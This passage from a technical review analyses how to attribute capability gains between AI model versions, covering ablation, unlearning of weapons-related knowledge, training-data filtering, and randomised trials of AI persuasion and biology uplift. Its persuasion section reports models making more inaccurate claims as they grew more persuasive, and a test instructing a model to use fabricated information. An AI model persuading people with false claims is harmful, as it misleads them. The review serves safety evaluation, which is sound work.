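| Skills that work without this knowledge | 20% → 5% | 60% → 45% | 40 points |
| This knowledge only | 20% → 5% | 60% → 5% | none |
| Planning only, on tasks that are impossible without this knowledge | 20% → 0% | 60% → 0% | none |

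In the top row, removing the knowledge lowers each model's score by 15 points. The 40-point gap between them remains, so the removal explains none of the rise. In the middle row, extra knowledge produced the whole rise, and the gap disappears when the knowledge is removed. But the gap also disappears in the bottom row, where the upgrade didn't change the models' knowledge.

Removal sets the mediator to zero in both models, so the remaining gap is a controlled direct effect at zero. To find the natural direct effect, researchers would have to reduce the new model's knowledge only to the old model's level. In the middle row, that would lower the new model's score from 60% to 20% and leave no direct effect. In the bottom row, the score would stay at 60%, because the new model had no more knowledge than the old one.

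### Benchmark Profiling

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) used ablation in *Benchmark Profiling* to find which abilities common benchmarks depend on. Drawing on a standard model of human intelligence, they chose ten abilities: analogical, commonsense, deductive, inductive, quantitative, spatial and temporal reasoning; recall of a passage just read; recall of stored facts; and understanding how people or things in a text are related. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each ability.

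The researchers then looked for the parameters that each ability relies on. They briefly fine-tuned the model on the ability's questions to measure how its error responds to each parameter, discarded the fine-tuned version, and ranked the parameters by:

importance = |slope of the error with respect to the parameter × value of the parameter|

A parameter's importance is its value multiplied by the slope of the error with respect to that parameter. This product approximates how much the error would change if the parameter were zero. A parameter with a value of 0.2 and a slope of 0.5 has an importance of 0.1, while one with a value of 0.01 and a slope of 2 has an importance of 0.02.

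The researchers set to zero the top 1.024% of parameters in the original model's blocks of neurons (MLP layers), leaving the attention heads unchanged. They tried values from 0.001% to 4.096% and chose the smallest that gave a clear signal. This produced ten models, each with a different ability damaged, and they tested each one on ten benchmarks. They mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and repeated the analysis on two other models with about 7 billion parameters.

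The Ability Impact Score (AIS) is the share of the model's above-chance performance that the ablation removes:

AIS = (intact score − score after ablation) / (intact score − chance score)

If a model scores 0.75 on a four-choice test and 0.65 after ablation, the AIS is (0.75 − 0.65) / (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.2.

An evaluator can't compare these scores directly across an upgrade. In the top row of the first table, with chance at zero, the knowledge is worth 15 points in both models, but its AIS falls from 0.75 in the old model to 0.25 in the new one only because the new model's total is larger.

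#### Surprising profiles

Several benchmarks depended only weakly on the ability they are supposed to test. The table shows some of the scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Benchmark | Ablations with the largest effect | Ablation of the ability it is meant to test |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | Stored facts 0.091, relationships 0.087 | Quantitative reasoning 0.060 |
| LogiQA (logic) | Temporal 0.033, commonsense 0.033 | Deductive reasoning 0.019 |
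| CommonsenseQA | Inductive 0.064, spatial 0.056 | Commonsense reasoning 0.026 |
| HumanEval (programming) | Relationships 0.328, commonsense 0.273 | – |
| MBPP (programming) | Inductive 0.132, three others at 0.122 | – |

Ablating quantitative reasoning lowered the maths score less than the ten ablations did on average (0.068). Ablating commonsense reasoning tied for the smallest effect on CommonsenseQA. Kim and colleagues conclude that benchmarks draw on mixtures of abilities that their labels describe poorly, and that programming tests require an especially broad range of abilities.

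A few scores were negative, meaning that the model did better after losing an ability. Kim and colleagues suggest that outside knowledge can lead a model to plausible wrong answers on LogiQA, where the correct answer follows from the text alone. They put the LogiQA gains at 1–2 percentage points, but their full table implies gains of less than one point there and less than a tenth of a point on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. Both are small enough that they could easily be noise.

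The larger scores are uncertain too, because the published figures are inconsistent. Ablating passage recall lowered accuracy on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, from 17.9% to 12.0%. The formula gives an AIS of 0.33 for this drop, but the table of scores lists 0.09. If 0.33 is correct, NQ-Open depends on passage recall more than either programming test does.

#### Are the ablated parameters specific to the ability?

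The profiles may also arise because the ablated parameters don't correspond to the abilities they are named after. All ten question sets are multiple-choice and come from the same model, so many of the most important parameters may just help with reading a question and picking an option. The ten MBPP scores all lie between 0.092 and 0.132, as one would expect if every ablation damaged the same general mechanisms.

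To check the questions, the researchers had ten volunteers read a sample and pick the ability each one tested. The volunteers picked the intended ability 92.2% of the time, ranging from 74% to 100% across abilities. This suggests that the questions test the intended abilities, but it isn't evidence about the parameters. The researchers also found that ablating both attention heads and neurons cut accuracy on GSM8K from 77% to about 10% and left the model writing repetitive nonsense. Ablating only neurons left it fluent, though a fluent model can still have lost something other than the intended ability.

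They also compared the three models' profiles and reported an average similarity of 0.64, where 1 means identical. But under the published formula, two unrelated profiles with evenly spread scores would average around 0.8, so 0.64 is hardly evidence of agreement.

Two further tests would address the problem. The first is to zero the same number of randomly chosen parameters, to measure the general damage to subtract from each score. The second is to give each ablated model all ten question sets. If the parameters removed for "deductive reasoning" are specific to that skill, scores should fall far more on the deductive questions than on the other nine sets. Evaluators who wanted to ablate "planning" in two successive models would need to run both tests on both models, since zeroing the same percentage of parameters might do more damage in one than in the other.

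### Compensation

A network can also lose an important component and still perform nearly as well. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disabled one attention layer during factual recall, another attention layer increased its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested single attention heads on a million tokens of text and found similar but incomplete compensation for many heads in later layers.

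Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the network isn't responding to damage at all. Some components already work against the main one in the intact model, and they stop doing so when its signal disappears. The researchers had four models judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect. They varied the signal in these neurons gradually and found that the contribution of another component, r, follows a straight line:

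contribution of r = own + γ × λ

λ is the strength of the main signal, with 1 for the intact model, 0 for no signal and −1 for a reversed signal. "Own" is what r contributes when the main signal is absent. If γ is negative, r is a counterweight.

For example, suppose the main neuron adds 10 points to the correct answer, and a counterweight contributes 1 on its own and has a γ of −3. The counterweight then contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 once the main signal is gone. Removing the signal removes 10 points but raises the counterweight's contribution by 3, so the answer loses only 7. The neuron therefore has a direct effect of 10, an indirect effect of −3 through the counterweight, and a total effect of 7. Ablation measures the total effect, which correctly predicts the result of removing the neuron but understates what the neuron adds directly.

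Of the 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to the results at three signal strengths predicted the results at intermediate strengths well. The evidence is strong for this task, but judging short statements is much simpler than carrying out a long cyberattack. The researchers also selected components whose output concerned truth or falsity, so we can't use the 52 out of 68 to estimate how common counterweights are elsewhere in a network.

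Compensation can badly mislead an evaluator who is trying to explain why a new model scores higher than an old one. Suppose the score rises from 20% to 60% entirely because the new model plans better, and both models would score 10% without any planning. In the new model, a second component can do most of the planning if the main planning component fails. Ablating the main component therefore lowers the old model's score to 10% but the new model's only to 55%. The gap between the models grows from 40 to 45 points, and the evaluator wrongly concludes that planning explains none of the rise.

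Ablating both components together would correct this error if the evaluator knows about the second one. Varying the signal gradually also helps. Ahmad and colleagues show that common forms of ablation, such as setting a neuron to zero or to its average value, remove a different amount of signal on every prompt. What looks like the same ablation can therefore remove very different amounts of signal from two models.

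### Unlearning hazardous knowledge

Unlearning starts from the knowledge to be removed, whereas ablation starts from a set of parameters and the researcher has to show which ability they serve. In 2024, researchers introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a common way to measure the results of unlearning. Its multiple-choice questions cover biology, cybersecurity and chemistry related to weapons and attacks. The researchers also introduced RMU, a method that trains a model so that hazardous text produces scrambled activations while other text is processed much as before.

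LOCUS, a more recent method from *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026), first looks for the parts of the network that handle the hazardous material. It pairs each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and patches activations in both directions to measure how necessary and sufficient each component is for the hazardous answer. In Qwen3-8B, the top 20% of components accounted for about 58% of the total effect, and the rest of the effect was spread widely through the network.

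LOCUS then edits a small share of the parameters in those components, avoiding changes that would affect other abilities. The table compares LOCUS with gradient ascent, which trains the whole network to do worse on the hazardous material.

| Qwen3-8B | Average WMDP score | General performance retained |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.1% | 100% |
| After LOCUS | 38.9% | 95.8% |
| After gradient ascent | 39.8% | 87.4% |

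LOCUS and gradient ascent both removed about 60% of the above-chance score, but gradient ascent did about three times as much damage to other abilities. If an evaluator used gradient ascent and then found that the model did worse on a cyber range, some of the drop would come from this general damage. The same would be true of LOCUS, but the general damage would be smaller.

The lower WMDP scores don't necessarily reflect lost facts alone. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer, which takes no knowledge of biology, scores 46% on the biology questions. Qwen3-8B scored below that after LOCUS, at 37.8%, so the procedure may also have disrupted the model's ability to handle questions on this topic.

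Researchers can apply unlearning by degrees, which is its most useful feature for explaining an upgrade. Das and Roy lowered Qwen3-8B's average to 53.7% by editing 0.1% of its parameters and to 41.2% by editing 1%. If an old model scored 54% on the same questions, an evaluator could reduce a new model's knowledge to about that level and then rerun the dangerous task. The result would approximate the natural direct effect, which complete removal can't provide. It wouldn't be exact, because two models with the same average may know different facts, only some of which help with the task.

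Some unlearning methods leave the model's weights unchanged. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects the model's activations while it runs. On Zephyr-7B, this cut the cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and lowered the score on MMLU, a general test of academic knowledge, by less than one point. An evaluator could switch such an intervention on and off within one task, for instance withholding knowledge while the model plans and restoring it while the model carries out the plan. This would help isolate the effect that knowledge has through planning.

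Das and Roy point out that a low score doesn't prove that the information has left the network. This is a serious weakness in a safeguard but less serious in an attribution experiment, where the model only has to be unable to use the knowledge during the test.

### Filtering the training data

Researchers can avoid the question of what remains in the network by never training the model on the material. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained some models on all the data and others on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The training was otherwise the same, so differences between the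 models beyond chance variation are effects of the filtering.

To exclude test-taking tricks, the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also used a second format, cloze, which never presents the options side by side and instead measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page that accompanies the released models, gives the scores.

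| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Unfiltered, then circuit breaking | 27.4% | 24.4% | 42.7% |

Filtering removed all of the above-chance performance in the cloze format but only 42% of it in the multiple-choice format. The filtered model can probably still use general reasoning to rule out some of the listed options. How much a score depends on knowledge therefore varies with the question format, even for the same models and the same removed text.

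Circuit breaking, in the last row, trains a finished model in a way that disrupts its internal processing of harmful material. The version in the table adds training against attempts to bring the material back. Its cloze score is the same as the filtered model's, so the two methods look equivalent on that score alone.

The researchers told them apart by supplying the missing facts. They took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each. In the closed-book version, the model being tested saw only the question, and in the open-book version it also saw the abstract. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the study, reports that the filtered model scored close to chance in the closed-book version and close to the unfiltered model in the open-book version. The circuit-breaking model did poorly even when it was given the abstract containing the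 answer.

Filtering therefore removed facts but left the ability to use them largely intact, while circuit breaking disabled that ability as well. *Benchmark Profiling* lacks this kind of evidence that a removal was specific. An evaluator who removes a sub-skill should always try supplying it from outside, because if the score recovers, the removal probably damaged little else. Here, however, the abstracts made the questions trivial, so the recovery shows only that the filtered model could find an answer in a short text. It might still have struggled to combine many supplied facts in a long task.

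Filtering requires training another model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative in which developers steer the hazardous knowledge into a small set of parameters during training and can delete that set afterwards. One training run then produces a model with the knowledge and a model without it. If a developer did this for two successive models, evaluators could test both the old and the new model with and without the knowledge.

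#### When removal does shrink the gain

In the first example, the gap between the models remained after the removal, but in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found a case where it did not. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They trained some models on all the text, while for others they removed either whole medical documents or only the medical words and phrases within documents.

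The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. The largest model trained without medical words and phrases predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing power. Removing whole documents instead gave a factor of about 30. With either kind of filter, the 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance on two medical exams but about as well as the unfiltered model on subjects outside biology and medicine.

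With invented scores, the pattern looks like this:

| | Small model | Large model | Gain from scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| With medical text | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| Without medical text | 27% | 35% | 8 points |

Here, 22 of the 30 points come from an interaction between model size and medical text. The experiment can't fully separate their effects, because Rathi and Radford trained their larger models on more text, as developers normally do. The larger models therefore had more medical examples to learn from as well as more parameters.

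### Why larger models learn rare tasks

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, controlled both model size and the frequency of examples to separate their effects. They trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, mixed with two artificial tasks that the text was very unlikely to contain. One task was to say which of two symbols came later in a hidden order, and the other was a form of addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock. The examples ranged in frequency from about 1,000 per training batch to one every ten batches. The researchers kept half of the 10,000 possible examples for testing, so a model could do well only by learning the rule.

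Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks. Because the researchers set model size and task frequency themselves, the experiment tests what causes a gain. Most removal studies compare a model with and without an ability, but this one shows what has to change for the ability to appear.

#### Competition for space

The researchers explain the result with a simplified network that has room for N features, which are patterns it can use to make predictions. Each feature has a utility:

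utility = frequency of the task × importance of the feature within the task

The best network of size N keeps the N features with the highest utility. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and the features within each task have importances of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying each importance by the task's share of the data gives the common task's first five features utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, and the rare task's first feature a utility of 0.05. The rare feature ranks fifth, so a network with room for four features never learns it, however long it trains, and a network with room for five does.

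Raising the rare task's share to 12% has the same effect as enlarging the network. The task's first feature then ranks third, so the network with four places learns it. If an upgrade both adds a fifth place and raises the share to 12%, either change alone would have been enough for the network to learn the feature, so leave-one-out testing would show no effect from removing either one.

#### Forgetting between examples

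The theory also has to explain how a network learns from examples it rarely sees. Huang and colleagues argue that small models keep forgetting them. Each rare example moves the parameters slightly in the right direction, but training on common tasks then moves them elsewhere before the next rare example appears. A large model has already learned the common tasks well, so training on them changes its parameters less, and it retains more of what it learned from the rare examples.

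To test this, the researchers kept the total number of examples constant and changed only their spacing. They inserted one example in every batch, ten every ten batches, and so on up to 100 every 100 batches. Performance got worse as the gaps grew. Among the simplified networks, long gaps harmed the narrow ones much more than the wide ones.

They also measured how far the updates from ordinary text pointed along the direction that mattered for the comparison task, where zero means no interference. The average was 0.10 for the 20-million-parameter model, though it varied widely from batch to batch, and practically zero for the billion-parameter model.

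In mediation terms, model size is the cause, interference is the mediator and learning the rare task is the outcome. The evidence that size affects interference is direct, but the link from interference to learning is less certain because no experiment changed interference while keeping model size fixed. The spacing experiment comes closest, since longer gaps give ordinary text more time to overwrite what the model has learned about the rare task. Huang and colleagues say their account complements other explanations, such as that larger models can represent more complex solutions or need fewer examples.

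Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, even though a filter that misses some documents makes a topic rare without eliminating it, and larger models are better at learning rare material. This is compatible with the theory, because a large filtered model can learn more than a small filtered one and still fall further behind an unfiltered model of its own size. Neither study went beyond 4 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether this continues in much larger models.

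To apply the result to a dangerous capability, developers would need to know how often each sub-skill appears in the training data. They could estimate this for a narrow body of facts by searching for the relevant documents. Planning is much harder to count because it appears in many forms, from recipes to software projects. Huang and colleagues used artificial tasks because natural ones are difficult to measure.

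## Persuasion and uplift trials with human participants

Some dangers depend on how models affect people, whereas every experiment described so far measures whether a model passes a task. Mass persuasion changes people's opinions or behaviour, and many kinds of misuse depend on what a person manages to do with a model's help. Researchers measure these outcomes by randomly assigning people to different models, or to no model, and comparing the results. This gives a fair estimate of the total effect of changing the model, but dividing that effect among its causes is harder than it was with swapped plans, because researchers can't reset people as they can models.

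### What made newer models more persuasive

The largest study of AI persuasion appeared in *Science* in December 2025. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 19 models and 707 political issues, and collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to change their opinion, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

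The researchers also randomised the model, the persuasion strategy in its prompt and, in some experiments, its post-training, which is any training after the initial stage of learning to predict text. The table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect.

| Change | Added effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o of August 2024 → GPT-4o of March 2025 | +3.50 |
| Reward model added to open-weight Llama models | +2.32 |
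| Prompt that asks for facts and evidence, against a basic prompt | +2.29 |
| Ten times more training compute, same post-training | +1.83 |
| Ten times more training compute, developers' own post-training | +0.32 (95% interval −1.18 to 1.85) |
| Information about the participant | +0.43 |
| Fine-tuning Llama models on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) |

The GPT-4o row shows the kind of model upgrade this analysis is meant to explain. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gain to post-training because, by outside estimates, the two versions used the same training compute. OpenAI has not published the figures, so this attribution is plausible but not certain.

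The researchers gave a set of open-weight models identical post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations to isolate the effect of scale. Persuasiveness rose clearly with compute among these chat-tuned models. The researchers found no reliable rise among models that developers had post-trained in their own ways, and the newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger. Differences in training data could still account for part of the rise among the chat-tuned models, because the five with the least compute all belong to the Qwen family and the two with the most belong to the Llama family.

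Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that post-training matters more than scale because the GPT-4o upgrade added 3.50 points, more than the 3.19 points they predict from a hundredfold increase in compute. That prediction uses a slope of 1.59 points per tenfold increase, pooled across all the models. With the slope of 1.83 from the cleaner comparison, a hundredfold increase would add 3.66 points, slightly more than the upgrade did. Post-training still added about as much as a hundredfold increase in compute, but the data don't show that it added more.

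### The number of claims as a mediator

The researchers attribute these gains to information density, the number of checkable factual claims a model makes in a conversation. GPT-4o extracted the claims. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers.

The main evidence came from the prompts, which each told the model to use a particular strategy, such as telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values, or presenting facts and evidence (the information prompt). The information prompt produced the most claims and the largest effect, 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but its interval was wide, from 0.09 to 0.99.

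The July preprint by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave a correlation of 0.76 and the same slope. The other differences are also small. For the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training, the estimated effect on people who initially disagreed fell from 26.5 to 26.1 points, the number of claims per conversation rose from 22.1 to 22.5, and the share of inaccurate claims rose from 29.7% to 30.0%.

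#### What "44% of the variability" means

The figure most likely to be read as a mediation result is that information density explains 44% of the variability in persuasive effects across all conditions, and 75% among developer-trained models. Both figures are the same in the preprint and the final version. They come from a two-stage regression:

1. A random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, predicts the number of claims in each condition from the experiment, model, post-training, prompt and use of personal information.
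2. A linear regression predicts participants' final opinions from these predicted counts, their initial opinions and the experiment they took part in.

The researchers compare the variance this regression explains, R², with two benchmarks. The baseline regression leaves out the claims. The upper-bound regression adds a direct prediction of the average opinion change in each condition, so it captures nearly everything that differs between conditions. The share is then:

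share = (R² with claims − R² baseline) / (R² upper bound − R² baseline)

With invented values of 0.711, 0.700 and 0.725, the share would be 0.011 / 0.025, or 44%. This share is calculated only from the average results of the conditions, so most differences between individual people drop out.

The share of variance that the number of claims explains can differ greatly from the share of the persuasive effect that the claims cause. Suppose three conditions produce 5, 10 and 20 claims, and each claim adds 0.1 points to the effect. Conditions with more claims also have better-organised arguments, which add another 0.2 points per claim. The effects are then 1.5, 3 and 6 points. The number of claims explains 100% of the variance, although the claims themselves cause only a third of each effect. Explained variance can also understate the claims' contribution. If every condition produced 10 claims,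 their number would explain none of the variance, even if the claims caused the whole effect.

Even without confounding, a factor's share of the variance in opinion can differ from its share of the gain between models, because variance depends on squared effects. Suppose claims and tone vary independently between conditions, with claims shifting opinion by 3 points in either direction and tone by 1 point. Claims then account for 90% of the variance. But if a new model improves both from their low to their high setting, claims account for 6 of the 8 points gained, or 75%.

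#### The share of a gain

We can estimate an indirect effect by multiplying the increase in claims by the slope from claims to persuasion, as in Baron and Kenny's method. The clearest case is the reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would persuade most. With this selection, the Llama models made 1.15 more claims per conversation, and their persuasive effect rose by 2.32 points. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain.

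The calculation below, which is not in the study, applies the same slope to two more comparisons. The last row compares the average conversation with the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive.

| Comparison | Extra claims | Predicted gain from claims | Actual gain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Llama models | 1.15 | 0.35 | 2.32 | 15% |
| Reward model, developer-trained models (third experiment) | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 12% |
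| Most persuasive conditions against the average | 16.9 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 78% |

Claims seem to account for most of the difference in the last row but little of the gain from reward modelling. Hackenburg and colleagues are right that conditions with more claims tended to be more persuasive, but the claims didn't necessarily produce each gain. To explain the whole gain in the first row, each claim would have to add 2 points, almost seven times the estimate. The reward model presumably picked replies with better-chosen facts, clearer arguments or a more suitable tone, which a count of claims wouldn't capture.

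The number of claims probably doesn't explain all of the 3.50-point rise from the GPT-4o upgrade. For that, the new version would have needed to make about 12 more claims per conversation than the old one. It made more than 25 with the information prompt but fewer than 10 with the others, or roughly 12 on average if the prompts were equally common, so the old version would have had to make almost none. That is unlikely, since the average across all conditions was 5.6. The new version's lead was also largest with the information prompt, so the size of the rise depends on how evaluators prompt the models.

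#### Why the slope may be wrong

All these shares depend on the slope of 0.30, and the experiments randomised the prompts, not the number of claims. The information prompt may also make a model sound more expert, cite more sources or stay closer to the topic. If these changes persuade people, the slope includes their effects and is too steep. The slope could also be too shallow, because a storytelling prompt reduces the number of claims but adds stories, which may offset some of the persuasion lost by making fewer claims. The last row of the table is the least independent evidence, because many of the most persuasive conversations probably used the same information prompt that largely determined the slope.

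The reward-model setup could provide a better test. At each turn, researchers would pick one candidate reply at random, count its claims, and use the reward model to choose only among candidates with the same number. The remaining gain would be close to the natural direct effect of reward modelling, because the number of claims would be the same as without the reward model. Comparing this with the unrestricted gain would show how much of the gain depends on making more claims. The test would need enough candidates at each turn that several have the same number of claims.

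### Whether false claims persuade

The changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. The share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower for the newer GPT-4o than for the older version. Of the newer version's claims, 62% were accurate with the information prompt and 78% with other prompts. False claims could be a cause of the greater persuasiveness or a by-product of making more claims.

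Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points and persuasion fell by a non-significant 0.73 points. They take this as some evidence that false claims are a by-product. The test is weak because the instruction hardly changed the model's behaviour, adding only half an inaccurate claim to a conversation with 20 claims.

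Two other results also suggest that inaccurate claims don't make the models more persuasive. When the researchers predicted the average opinion change in each condition from both the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones, the inaccurate claims had no significant positive effect of their own. Fine-tuning Llama models on persuasive conversations raised their share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points without making the models detectably less persuasive. A developer could probably make a persuasive model more truthful, but this probably wouldn't make it much less persuasive.

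### Experiments that forbid facts

A more direct way to test the role of facts is to stop the model from using them. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) used this approach in a study of 1,290 US adults who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described their theory, then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which GPT-4 tried to change their minds. The study varied one feature of the conversation at a time.

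| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its answers short | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| AI told to use no evidence, counterargument or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the ban on facts and reasoning clearly weakened the effect, by about 65%. In a second study, belief fell by 1.4 points among people who talked about an unrelated topic. If an unrelated conversation would have lowered belief by the same amount here, the ban removed about three quarters of the real effect. The other changes may still matter somewhat, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 to 7 points.

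Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested chatbots that argued for a candidate before two elections in 2025. Science in Poland reports that barring the chatbot from using facts reduced its effect by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. AI persuasion therefore depended heavily on factual argument in three experiments on different topics and in different countries.

The trials do not consistently show that more claims are more persuasive. When Costello and colleagues told the AI to keep its answers short, the number of claims fell from 26.2 to 17.7 per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, belief should have fallen by 2.6 points less than in the standard version. It fell by about 2.7 points more, and the 95% interval for the difference, from 1.5 points less to 6.9 more, excludes the prediction. Under the ban on facts, the AI still made about 7 claims per conversation,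 of which fewer than one was a specific factual claim. Either the first few claims produce most of the effect, or the kind of claim matters rather than the number. But the slope of 0.30 came from political opinions in the UK and a different method of counting claims, so it may not apply to conspiracy theories.

The ban also led the AI to tell more stories, use more analogies and appeal more to empathy, so the 7-point loss combines the effect of removing facts with the effect of whatever replaced them. This is a general problem with removing something from a conversation, because the model will replace it with something else.

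#### A path model that explains too much

Costello and colleagues tried to separate these changes with a mediation model. GPT-4o rated the AI's first message in each conversation on 16 persuasion strategies, and the researchers combined these ratings into five mediators: facts and evidence, sources and experts, rapport, stories, and appeals to harm and empathy. Only the first two were associated with larger falls in belief. The drop in facts and evidence had an indirect effect of −11.1 points, which was 69% of the ban's total indirect effect.

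On these numbers, the five indirect effects add up to about −16 points, more than twice the 7-point loss that the experiment measured. The total is right only if the direct effect is about +9 points, which would mean that banning facts made the AI much more persuasive in some other way. More likely, the slopes are too steep. The experiment randomised the instructions but not the strategies in each message, and a theory that is easy to rebut will attract more factual rebuttals and also be easier to give up. This is the same confounding by difficulty that affects plans and task success. The 69% is therefore much weaker evidence than the simple comparison between the standard version and the ban.

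#### From one model to two

None of these comparisons explains why a newer model persuades better than an older one. Forbidding a model to use facts, like removing knowledge from it, shows only what success depends on.

The second study by Costello and colleagues used GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4, and belief fell by 14.6 points in the standard conversation instead of 10.9. Logical inferences made up 16% of the newer model's claims, compared with 4% of the older model's. Comparing the studies can't establish that better reasoning produced the gain, or even that the newer model was more persuasive, because they recruited different people, selected eligible conspiracy theories differently and wrote the belief statements with different prompts. Testing the explanation would take one trial with four groups: each model with and without permission to use logical arguments.

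### When the outcome is an action

The mediator can also depend on which outcome is measured. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro try to persuade UK adults to sign a real petition with their own name and email address. The two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people and covered eight causes. Talking with the AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

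In the first experiment, the information prompt had almost three times as much effect on support for the petition as other prompts did, but no more effect on signing it.

| Prompt (first experiment) | Effect on support (standard deviations) | Effect on signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | +0.20 | +12 |
| Other | +0.07 | +13 |

The second experiment compared eight strategies. Information was among the best for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, at 16.2 percentage points. A combined strategy, which let the model choose among the other seven, was the best for getting signatures, at 23.7 points. In conditions where participants said they learned more, attitudes changed more (a correlation of 0.87 in the first experiment), but signatures were not more common (−0.15).

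Hackenburg and colleagues also found no correlation between a condition's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing, but with only 15 conditions, the correlation of 0.05 in the first experiment is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The randomised comparison of prompts is better evidence that facts play a different role in the two outcomes.

The likely reason is that the conversations affected different people in different ways. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who already did. Facts can change the minds of the first group, but the second group needs a reason to act now. If an upgrade only made a model better at presenting facts, an attitude test might show a large rise in persuasive ability even though the model had become no better at getting people to act. Signing a petition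 is also a small step, and the researchers paid people to take part, so these results may not apply to more demanding actions or to people who can simply close the chat.

### Uplift trials in biology

Uplift trials ask how much more people can do with AI help than without it. In biology, this is closer to the risk that worries governments than a model's own test score is, because someone still has to do the laboratory work. If Y(a) is a participant's success with model a, and Y(none) is success without AI, then:

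uplift of model a = E[Y(a)] − E[Y(none)]

The rise in uplift from an old model to a new one is E[Y(new)] − E[Y(old)], because the control group cancels out. This only works if both models are tested in the same trial, since uplift figures from separate trials can also differ because of their participants, tasks and control groups.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest and longest randomised trial of novices doing complex biological tasks in a physical laboratory. The main outcome was whether participants completed a linked series of tasks, and access to language models did not improve the completion rate. But few people in either group completed the series, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. For example, if AI help doubled the completion rate from 5% to 10%, a trial with 100 people in each group would find a statistically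 significant difference only about a quarter of the time.

Exploratory analyses suggested that AI helped novices start tasks and get further through the protocols. This could be an early sign of uplift, but it also makes success rates at the later steps harder to compare, because some people may reach those steps only with AI's help. The same selection problem arises when few runs reach the later stages of a model's test.

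#### The user's own skill

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The researchers suggest that a demonstration may convey tacit knowledge, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy, better than text does. They also point out that many biology benchmarks use questions written by experts in technical language. A novice may not know enough to ask such questions, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the model will help them.

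A simple example shows how much the user can matter. Suppose success requires the user to ask the right question, the model to answer it correctly, and the user to carry out the answer by hand. Both users below ask the right question half the time, and an upgrade raises the model's accuracy from 50% to 90%.

| User | Chance of carrying out the answer | Success with old model | Success with new model | Gain |
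|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 2 points |
| Trained technician | 80% | 20% | 36% | 16 points |

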